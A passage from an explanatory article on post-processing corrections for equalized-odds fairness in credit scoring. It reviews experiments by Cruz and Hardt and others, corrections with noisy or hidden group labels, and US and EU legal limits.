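|f_a − f_b| ≤ r and |t_a − t_b| ≤ r,

with each point (f_a, t_a) inside the region under that group's own ROC curve. Here f and t are the rates for the whole population:

f = Σ_a P(A = a | Y = 0)·f_a and t = Σ_a P(A = a | Y = 1)·t_a.

A curve estimated from a sample has finitely many corners, so each region is a polygon, and the requirement to stay inside it can be written as linear inequalities. The problem is then a linear program, which a solver finishes in seconds. Setting r = 0 gives the 2016 correction, and r = 1 removes the constraint, which is unprocessing.

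In the earlier credit-score example, exact equalized odds gave both groups a false positive rate of 30%, a true positive rate of 80% and an error rate of 25%. If the lender permits a gap of 5 points, group 0's rates stay the same, while group 1 moves to a false positive rate of 26.7% and a true positive rate of 85%. Group 1's error rate falls to 20.8% and the average falls to 22.9%, close to the 22.5% that the lender could achieve without any constraint. Group 1's new rates lie on its own ROC curve, so the lender can achieve them with a single cutoff between 650 and 700, without randomizing. Cruz and Hardt illustrate their program with a case in which a 5-point tolerance also makes randomization unnecessary.

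### Eleven thousand models

Five of the data sets come from the 2018 American Community Survey, an annual survey by the US Census Bureau. The protected attribute was race, and the main experiment used the four largest groups: White, Black, Asian and Other.

| Prediction task | People | Model with the most accurate scores |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.6 million | Boosted trees, ordinary training |
| Public health coverage | 1.1 million | Boosted trees, ordinary training |
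| Commute time | 1.4 million | Boosted trees with the correlation remover |
| Change of address | 0.6 million | Boosted trees with grid search |
| Employment | 2.3 million | Boosted trees with the correlation remover |

Cruz and Hardt repeated all five tasks with only the White and Black groups. For the eleventh setting, they used 49,075 records from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey to predict whether a person would use medical services at least ten times in a year.

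They started with four standard types of model: boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. They combined these with five fairness methods:

- *Learned fair representations* re-encodes the data to hide group membership, and the *correlation remover* strips out each feature's linear correlation with the group. Both work before training, and each can precede any of the four models.
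- *Exponentiated gradient* retrains a model many times with different weights on the examples and mixes the results. It works with all four models.
- *Grid search* also trains many reweighted models but selects one. It works with every type except neural networks.
- *FairGBM* builds the constraint into boosted trees.

Adding the four unconstrained models makes 20 combinations. Each was trained with 50 random sets of hyperparameters (choices made before training, such as the number of trees), for a total of 1,000 models per experimental setting. Trying many sets gave the rival methods a good chance of doing well, because a model's disparity can vary widely with its hyperparameters.

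For each census task, they used 60% of the data for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They unprocessed all 1,000 models on the validation data and selected the most accurate, regardless of fairness. They then corrected that model for every gap from zero up to the model's own gap, in steps of one percentage point, and compared the results with the original 1,000 models on the test data.

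Corrected versions of the selected model matched or beat all the other methods in every setting. Exponentiated gradient and FairGBM came closest. The two methods applied before training did poorly as fairness methods, and learned fair representations achieved small gaps only with a large loss of accuracy.

Another part of the study suggests why the competing methods gained so little. On the income data, models trained with exponentiated gradient or FairGBM had lower accuracy and smaller gaps than ordinary models. After unprocessing, the two groups overlapped on both measures. The constraint seems to have mainly changed the models' decision thresholds, which a lender can adjust after training with almost no computation. Exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary boosted trees, and its gaps varied widely between runs.

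### Qualifications

On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt reason that these methods must have found better scores, since unprocessing would not otherwise have made the models so accurate. They suggest that some methods had an advantage in computing time. That could explain the result for grid search, but not for the correlation remover, which adds little computing time. With 50 random draws for each combination, a narrow lead may also be luck. The experiment supports correcting the best scores available, including those from a fairness method, but it does not show that a lender that trains only ordinary models will always do as well.

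Some of the 11 settings were also easy. The most accurate income model had a gap of 38 points across four groups but 16 points across two. With two groups, the most accurate models for employment and change of address had gaps below 1 point before any correction, so there was almost nothing to correct. Cruz and Hardt advise against using these two-group tasks to compare fairness methods.

The health survey was the smallest data set and gave the widest confidence intervals, which make it easier for the correction to "match" a rival method. Its results are therefore weaker evidence than those from the census tasks. Cruz and Hardt add that models trained on smaller data sets may be further from optimal, and they call for more research on when the correction stops being the best method.

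They suggest that boosted trees produce nearly optimal scores on tabular data, the case covered by the 2016 bound, and that this is why the 2017 counterexamples did not arise. This is plausible, but they could not check it because nobody knows the true probabilities for real people. The selected model was always built on boosted trees, so the main comparison is weak evidence about lenders restricted to a linear model with few features.

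Their selection rule can fail in some populations. In Woodworth and colleagues' population, the best cutoffs approve everyone in group 1 and refuse everyone in group 0, so unprocessing turns both the rule that predicts X and the Bayes optimal score into the classifier that outputs A. All three starting points are then equally accurate, and choosing by accuracy could pick any of them, including the classifier that outputs A, which is the only one that correction makes useless. Squared error would be a better guide for choosing between scores, since it is lower for the optimal score than for the best score based on A alone.

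In *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, Xian and Zhao (2024) read the census results as evidence that ordinary training methods produce scores good enough to correct. But they also find that inexact scores do more damage when the permitted gap is small. This may be one reason, besides the fairness condition itself, that corrected models often lose accuracy quickly as the gap approaches zero.

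### Small samples

A correction can also fail because the lender has too little data to calculate it. *Blackbox Postprocessing for Multiclass Fairness* (Putzel and Lee, 2022) extended the 2016 linear program to outcomes with more than two classes. The base output was the class that a random forest predicted. The correction needs a probability for every combination of group, predicted class and final class. With two groups, that means 18 probabilities for three classes and 50 for five.

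Putzel and Lee first calculated and tested the correction on the same people, which always brought the disparity to zero. They then calculated it on 80% of the people and tested it on the other 20%, rotating through five such splits:

| Data set | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after, same people | Accuracy after, new people | Disparity before | Disparity after, new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
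| Bar exam results | 22,406 | 88% | 88% | 83% | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Parkinson's severity | 5,875 | 93% | 91% | 82% | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Cannabis use | 1,885 | 74% | 71% | 61% | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Obesity level | 1,490 | 78% | 73% | 41% | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Disparity here is the average difference between groups in how often people of a given true class receive a given prediction. The correction increased disparity on three of the four data sets, making those models both less accurate and less fair on new people. It reduced disparity, as intended, only on the largest data set, which covers the bar exam.

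Sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole drop in accuracy on the obesity data. Each correction was calculated from about 1,190 people, or about 120 for each of the ten combinations of gender and predicted class. With samples of that size, the observed accuracy within a combination would typically be off by about 4 percentage points. This might lower the corrected model's accuracy by a few points, but not from 73% to 41%. If the five parts of the data differed systematically, for example because the file was sorted, each correction would have been applied to a different population from the one used to calculate it.

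Putzel and Lee also made 936 corrections on simulated data sets of 1,000 people with three classes. In the simulations with three groups, 30% of the corrections that minimized the plain error rate stopped predicting at least one class altogether. When the objective gave every combination of group and class equal weight, this share fell to 0.2%. Accuracy fell most when the original model was close to guessing for a minority group, which is consistent with the limit set by the least informative group.

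These tests are evidence that the correction needs enough data. None of them compared it with another method, so they don't show whether training under a constraint would have done better on the same small samples.

Narla, who corrected scores on eight evaluations, also found that the data used to set the cutoffs matter. The correction narrowed disparity in 9 of 14 cases where approval rates initially differed by more than 20 points, and widened it in 3 of 4 cases where they differed by less than 5. But Narla had set these cutoffs on the model's training data, where a model usually performs better than it does on new data. Each of the five failures among the 14 cases became an improvement when Narla either fitted the cutoffs on held-out data or required a minimum group size. Cruz and Hardt had always set their cutoffs on separate validation data. Narla's study also didn't test a rival method,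 so it doesn't compare methods at equal disparity.

### Other ways of limiting disparity

In *Where to Intervene?* (2026), Angelozzi and Arcolezi tested fairness methods on models trained with artificial records. A generator produces these records from real ones and adds noise to limit each person's influence on the result, a guarantee called differential privacy. They used three data sets about real people and one simulated population. The equalized odds correction was among the most reliable methods and often achieved or came close to the best trade-off between accuracy and disparity. Exponentiated gradient kept accuracy higher but removed less of the disparity.

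The equalized odds correction came from the AIF360 toolkit, whose version works on decisions. Models trained on noisy artificial records are probably further from optimal than models trained on the original records. The correction still did well, which suggests that good results in practice may not require near-optimal scores.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report less favorable results for separate group cutoffs in *You Only Debias Once*. They compared the cutoffs with their own method, YODO, which trains a neural network with two sets of weights, one for accuracy and the other for both accuracy and fairness. After training, the developer can blend the two sets in any proportion. The researchers concluded that the cutoffs reached only a "limited region" of the possible trade-offs and did not give a smooth curve.

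The base output was a score, but Han and colleagues tried cutoffs only in steps of 0.05. That gives 21 values per group and at most 441 pairs for two groups, so jumps between the results are expected. They do not describe randomizing between cutoffs, which would fill the spaces between these points, or searching for the best cutoffs at each permitted level of disparity. The comparison is therefore not between the best predictors at equal disparity. Their other objection is stronger, because separate cutoffs require the protected attribute for every new person, while YODO needs it only during training.

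A lender could also limit disparity during training and correct the rest afterwards, as Woodworth and colleagues recommend. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* tests this combination on income data and on results from a Brazilian school exam, with four or more classes in each. Training under the constraint continued until the equalized odds gap fell below a set level, between 10 and 20 points, and a correction was then applied. The combination occasionally did slightly better than either method alone, but usually performed between the two.

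The base model output a probability for each class, and the correction did not use the protected attribute directly. The results are curves of accuracy against disparity, so readers can compare the methods at equal disparity. These results do not contradict the 2017 theory, because the two-step procedure protects against a base model that has discarded useful information, and a model that outputs probabilities is less likely to have done so.

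### Heart signals, images and text

Cruz and Hardt used only tabular data. Zhou and Goel (2025), in *A Post-Processing-Based Fair Federated Learning Framework*, applied the correction to electrocardiograms and chest X-rays as well as to two common tabular data sets. In federated learning, several organizations train a shared model without pooling their data. Here four simulated organizations trained one model together, and each then corrected it on its own data. These are the averages when the data differed moderately between organizations:

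| Data | Protected attribute | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal reoffending (COMPAS) | Race | 67.0% | 60.2% | 39 points | 9 points |
| Income (Adult) | Sex | 84.2% | 81.0% | 16 points | 7 points |
| Electrocardiograms | Age over 60 | 77.0% | 64.8% | 34 points | 6 points |
| Chest X-rays | Gender | 86.7% | 86.4% | 5 points | 5 points |

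For the two medical data sets, accuracy means balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. A trivial predictor scores 50% on this measure, so the correction removed nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing on the electrocardiograms.

The type of data seems to matter less here than the size of the original gap. The correction substantially reduced predictive performance on the electrocardiograms and the tabular reoffending data, which both had large gaps. It barely reduced performance on the X-rays, where the gap was small and hardly changed. The X-ray result is therefore weak evidence that the correction works well for images.

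Zhou and Goel corrected decisions, although their neural networks also produced scores. Correcting the scores might have preserved more accuracy, as it did in the credit example. They also tried retraining only the last layer of the network with a penalty for unequal error rates. On the electrocardiograms, this raised balanced accuracy to 79.0% but left a gap of 32 points, compared with 6 points after the correction. Because the gaps differ so much, the results do not show which method is more accurate at equal disparity.

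Sakata and Fukuchi's experiment on face photos, described earlier, is more direct evidence that preparing a model for later correction can help with images, though it concerns approval rates, not error rates.

Han and colleagues tested YODO on text by classifying online comments as toxic or not, with gender and race as protected attributes. BERT, a 2018 language model, turned each comment into a list of numbers, and a small neural network used them to make the prediction. YODO offered a range of trade-offs between accuracy and fairness from a single training run, while the other approach needed 20 separately trained models. The reported comparison on text did not include an ordinary model with corrected cutoffs.

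## Correction when the attribute is hidden or recorded with errors

The standard correction requires knowing the protected attribute of every person being assessed. A lender may have only reports of the attribute that applicants deliberately scrambled, records that contain mistakes, or its own guesses. It can still limit disparity if it knows something about how the errors arise.

### Reports scrambled for privacy

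In *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020) suppose that each person reports their true group with probability π and otherwise reports one of the other groups at random. This technique, called randomized response, satisfies a privacy standard known as local differential privacy. With two groups and π = 75%, members of a group are three times as likely to report it as non-members, so no report reveals a person's group with certainty.

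Because the lender knows π, it can still recover each group's error rates. Take the lender's first model, which approved 560 of 800 repayers in group 0 (70%) and 480 of 600 in group 1 (80%). With π = 75%, the lender sees these numbers on average:

| | Repayers | Approved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report group 0 | 750 | 540 | 72% |
| Report group 1 | 650 | 500 | 77% |

The scrambling mixes the groups and makes a gap of 10 points look like 5. To undo it, the lender calculates

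number truly in group 0 = (0.75 × number reporting 0 − 0.25 × number reporting 1) / 0.5.

This gives (562.5 − 162.5)/0.5 = 800 repayers and (405 − 125)/0.5 = 560 approvals, so the true rate is 70%. Swapping the two reports gives 80% for group 1. With more than two groups, the lender inverts a matrix instead.

The calculation assumes that among people with the same true group and outcome, approval does not depend on the report. A model that reads the report violates this assumption, and can then look fair while treating one group terribly. Mozannar and colleagues construct such a model for a population where the files reveal the true group. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 repayers belong to group 1, and again π = 75%:

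| True group | Reported group | Repayers | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 675 | 350 |
| 1 | 0 | 225 | 150 |
| 0 | 1 | 25 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 75 | 0 |

The model approves exactly half of the repayers in each reported group, but nobody who is truly in group 0. This cannot happen with a model that uses only X. Mozannar and colleagues prove that such a model satisfies equalized odds for the reported groups if and only if it does so for the true ones. The equivalence holds only for exact equality, since a small gap between reported groups can accompany a larger one between true groups.

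### The changed linear program

Their method adapts the two-step procedure of Woodworth and colleagues. The first step trains a model on X alone, using exponentiated gradient to limit the gap between reported groups. The second step corrects the model's predictions and also uses the reported group. This is safe because the lender chooses how the final prediction depends on the reported group and can account for that dependence.

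Let k₀ and k₁ be the probabilities of keeping a "yes" for people who *report* group 0 and group 1, and let u₀ and u₁ be the probabilities of upgrading a "no". Somebody who is truly in group 0 then keeps a "yes" with probability

K₀ = πk₀ + (1 − π)k₁,

and K₁, U₀ and U₁ follow the same pattern. The lender solves the original linear program with these probabilities and the recovered error rates:

K₀f₀ + U₀(1 − f₀) = K₁f₁ + U₁(1 − f₁)

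K₀t₀ + U₀(1 − t₀) = K₁t₁ + U₁(1 − t₁),

with a small tolerance for sampling error. The objective must also use K and U with counts for the true groups. (The printed version pairs them with counts for the reported groups, which seems to be a slip.)

In the earlier coin-flip example, the model approved 10% of defaulters and 50% of repayers in group 0, and 30% and 90% in group 1. With π = 75%, the results are:

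| Method | Gap in true positive rates | Gap in false positive rates | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 40 points | 20 points | 25.0% |
| Original program, true groups | 0 | 0 | 31.8% |
| Original program, treating reports as true | 26 points | 13 points | 28.7% |
| Changed program | 0 | 0 | 35.4% |

The original program appears to work perfectly if the lender checks it against the reports, but it leaves well over half of each gap. The changed program removes the gaps but makes more mistakes, because scrambling limits how differently the lender can treat the two groups. K₀ and K₁ can differ by at most 2π − 1, or 0.5 here. If people told the truth only 55% of the time, the error rate would be 45.4%.

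### What the guarantee is worth

With high probability, the final gap is at most a constant times C²/(p²√n), where n is the number of people in the data, p is the share of the rarest combination of group and outcome, and C is a factor that grows as privacy gets stronger. For two groups, C = π/(2π − 1), which is 1.5 at π = 75% and 5.5 at π = 55%. Unlike the bound for the first step alone, this bound does not depend on how rich the class of models is. The final error rate exceeds that of the best fair mixture of models in the class by an amount that shrinks with more data and longer training, and grows with C.

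The constants make the bound on the gap useless as a guide to sample size. For π = 75%, p = 5% and 95% confidence, guaranteeing a gap below 5 points would take data on about 300 billion people. But by a rough calculation, if the groups are equally common among repayers, scrambling at π = 75% halves the apparent gap, so the lender needs about four times more data than it would without scrambling to measure the true gap equally well. At π = 55% it needs about 100 times as much.

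Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on census records for 48,842 people, predicting income and scrambling gender. The two-step predictor had a smaller gap than the first-step predictor at every privacy level, but it was less accurate.

They also consider people who choose whether to reveal their group. The lender can then measure the gap among those who reveal it, provided that, within each combination of group and outcome, revealing it is unrelated to the model's decision. If richer people who repay were more willing to reveal their group and the model favored the rich, the measured true positive rates would be too high. The lender also can't apply the second step to applicants who don't reveal their group, since that step needs at least a scrambled report of it.

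### Mistakes in the lender's records

Awasthi and colleagues study a lender whose past records contain wrong group labels but who knows the true group of each new applicant. The lender does not know how often the labels are wrong, so it runs the original program as if they were right. They prove that neither gap increases if two conditions hold:

1. Among people with the same true group and outcome, the recorded group is independent of the model's answer.
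2. For each outcome, the shares of wrong labels in the two groups add up to at most 100%, and neither share is 100%.

In the coin-flip example with 25% of group labels wrong at random, the correction reduces the gaps from 40 and 20 points to 17 and 9. The theorem limits each corrected gap to its original size times the sum of two probabilities among people with the outcome in question: that someone recorded in group 0 is really in group 1, and that someone recorded in group 1 is really in group 0. The sum here is 0.5, so the corrected gaps can be at most 20 and 10 points.

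The error rate in this case is 28.9%, lower than the 31.8% with correct labels. Wrong labels make the groups look more alike, so the program changes fewer answers. Awasthi and colleagues prove that wrong labels never increase the error rate if the four combinations of group and outcome are equally common, each has the same share of wrong labels (at most half), and the model is informative in both groups. This usually holds in less balanced populations too, but in one simulation the error rate rose from 40% to 40.7% when 5% of the labels were wrong.

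If the second condition fails, the correction can widen the gaps. With 60% of the labels wrong in the coin-flip example, the group that the model favors appears to be the disadvantaged one, and the gaps grow to 45 and 23 points.

Violating the first condition can do harm even when very few labels are wrong. In a counterexample by Awasthi and colleagues, a model approves 65% of repayers in group 0, 60% in group 1, and no defaulters. The records wrongly place 15% of group 0's refused repayers, or 5.25% of all its repayers, in group 1. Because only refused repayers are moved, group 0's approval rate appears to be 69% and group 1's 57%. The program then withdraws 17% of group 0's approvals, which lowers its true rate to 54%, so the gap between the groups reverses and grows from 5 points to 6.

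The first condition is plausible if the labels come from information that the model doesn't use. For example, Awasthi and colleagues suggest guessing race from surnames while predicting creditworthiness from income. The condition is less plausible for labels based partly on addresses, like those of the lending platform described earlier, because where people live may be related to what is in their credit files.

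In a test on 1,885 survey records about drug use, researchers guessed gender from two personality scores and were wrong 40% of the time. For amphetamines, the correction still reduced the gender gap in true positive rates from 8.5 to 7.6 points and the gap in false positive rates from 10.6 to 6.5. For cannabis, the gap in false positive rates grew from 5.2 to 7.3 points. They attribute this increase to the small sample, since correcting with the true gender also widened the gap. In a test on census income data, they changed group labels only for people whom the model had misjudged, which violates the first condition. The gap then grew sharply even with a moderate share of wrong labels.

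### When the lender can only guess

A lender with no group labels might use X to estimate each borrower's probability of belonging to each group, then weight borrowers by those probabilities. Mozannar and colleagues warn that this gives wrong answers for equalized odds, because the outcome also carries information about the group. In the population with ε = 0.1, 74% of people with X = 1 belong to group 1, but among repayers with X = 1 the share is 90%. With weights based on X alone, the rule that predicts X seems to approve 92% of repayers in group 1 and 58% in group 0, although the true rate is 80% in both. Weights based on X and Y together would give the right answer, but learning them generally requires data that record both group and outcome for the same people.

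*Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors* (Bharti, Yi and Sulam, 2023) assumes that no available data set contains both groups and outcomes. One data set contains features and groups, and is used to train a classifier that predicts the group. The other contains features and outcomes. Together they are enough to calculate the largest possible gap in equalized odds, but not the true gap.

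Let U₀ be the share of all people whom the classifier places in group 0 although they belong to group 1, and U₁ the share with the opposite mistake. For one outcome, say repayment, let r₀ and r₁ be the shares of all people who repay and whom the classifier places in each group, and let q₀ and q₁ be their approval rates. Write D = U₀ − U₁ and

S = 1/(r₁ + D) + 1/(r₀ − D)

B = r₁q₁/(r₁ + D) − r₀q₀/(r₀ − D).

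Group 1's true rate minus group 0's then lies between B − U₁S and B + U₀S. These bounds hold even if every wrong guess is about a repayer, but they require each approval rate qᵢ to lie between Uᵢ/rᵢ and 1 − Uᵢ/rᵢ, which the lender can check.

Even accurate guesses of the protected attribute leave a lot of uncertainty about the true gap. Suppose that r₀ and r₁ are both 25% and that the classifier is wrong about 4% of people, half in each direction. If the approval rates for the guessed groups are equal, the true gap can still be as large as 16 percentage points.

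If the classifier's mistakes all place members of one group in the other, equal rates for the guessed groups may not be the safest choice. Suppose the 4% are all members of group 0 whom the classifier places in group 1, and the lender approves 80% of repayers in both guessed groups. In the worst case, it refuses all the misplaced people. The true rates are then 0.20/0.21 = 95% in group 1 and 0.20/0.29 = 69% in group 0, a gap of 26 points. If the lender instead approves only 72% of repayers in guessed group 1, the largest possible gap falls to 16 points, whichever group it favors.

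The correction by Bharti and colleagues finds such rates with a linear program. It uses the guessed group in place of A and replaces the condition of equal rates with

B = (U₁ − U₀)·S/2,

which centers the range of possible gaps on zero. (The program as printed has two signs reversed in the denominators; the signs in the paper's Theorem 2 agree with its definitions.) When the two kinds of mistake are equally common, the condition reduces to equal rates for the guessed groups.

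They tested it on chest X-rays, using a classifier that predicted patients' sex with a 2.3% error rate. The correction lowered the largest possible gap in true positive rates from 10 percentage points to 6, with a small loss of accuracy. Because the researchers knew the patients' sex, they could see that equalizing rates between the predicted groups had produced a smaller actual gap than their method. They reply that a developer without the true labels couldn't know this. That is fair, but it means the method guarantees a limit on the gap and doesn't necessarily produce the fairest model. In a test on Californian health coverage data, the model gave so few false positives that the requirement on approval rates failed, and the method could not bound that gap.

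### Rules that read the file instead of the group

Another approach estimates each new applicant's group membership from X and uses the estimate in the decision. *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification* (Chen, Klochkov and Liu, 2024) starts from the most accurate classifier based on X and reverses its answer for selected applicants. A second model estimates how likely each combination of group and outcome is, given X. The method then computes a "bias score" for y = 0 and another for y = 1.

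s_y = ± [P(A = 0, Y = y | X)/P(A = 0, Y = y) − P(A = 1, Y = y | X)/P(A = 1, Y = y)] / (2c − 1),

where c is the chance that the original answer is right, and the sign is plus for a "yes" and minus for a "no". The bracket measures how much reversing the answer would change the gap, and 2c − 1 measures how much accuracy it would cost. The rule reverses the answer if a₀s₀ + a₁s₁ is greater than 1. The lender fits the weights a₀ and a₁ on past borrowers whose groups it knows.

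This rule can succeed where a derived predictor fails. In the population with ε = 0.1, suppose again that the model's inputs are X and a feature Z that matches A for 95% of people. The best classifier outputs Z, and correcting it with A gives a coin flip. With a₀ = a₁ = −0.1, the weighted sum of bias scores is 3.0 for people whose X and Z disagree and 0.27 for everybody else. The rule therefore reverses the classifier's output only when X and Z disagree, so the corrected output always equals X. It satisfies equalized odds with an error rate of 20%, without taking A as an input.

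This method avoids the collapse because it uses the applicant's file, so it isn't a derived predictor in the strict sense. The lender therefore needs the files, as well as past data that record features, groups and outcomes together. Someone with only the model's outputs cannot use it. If the features X fully determine the protected attribute A, the method for equal opportunity reduces to a separate cutoff for each group, as in the 2016 correction.

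Related methods make the same kind of adjustment. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) shifts each applicant's cutoff according to their estimated probability of belonging to each group. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) shows that, for equal opportunity without A, the direction of the best adjustment depends on which group the applicant most likely belongs to, and its size depends on how certain that guess is. Xian and Zhao's method also handles outcomes with more than two classes. Its gap is bounded by the multicalibration error of the model that predicts group and outcome, so a lender can limit disparity even with a poor credit score, although accuracy will suffer.

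These rules still treat people by group, but less precisely. An applicant from group 0 whose file resembles those of group 1 applicants gets the adjustment meant for group 1.

### Whether the law allows it

US credit law leaves little room for a correction that uses an applicant's race or sex. Regulation B, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), forbids lenders to consider either in any aspect of a credit transaction, unless the law permits or requires it. Basing a decision on an estimate of race could plausibly count as considering race too. The FDIC's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*, a manual from a US bank regulator, describes limits on asking applicants for their race or sex, with exceptions such as monitoring compliance. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) sets out the amendments that removed the disparate-impact provisions. These amendments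 also change the rules on discouraging applicants and on special purpose credit programs, but they do not lift the ban on considering race or sex. Special purpose programs serve people who would probably not get credit on ordinary terms, and could previously select them by race or sex. The amendments prohibit or restrict that, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*. On October 29, 2026, two organizations sued to overturn the changes, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

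The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, is more permissive about *calculating* a correction. Article 10(5) allows providers of high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring of individuals, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers may do this only if other data would not suffice, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. These conditions suit calculating a correction from past borrowers' data much better than reading A for every new applicant, which would also have to comply with discrimination law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to the organizations that use them, so the wording may have changed.
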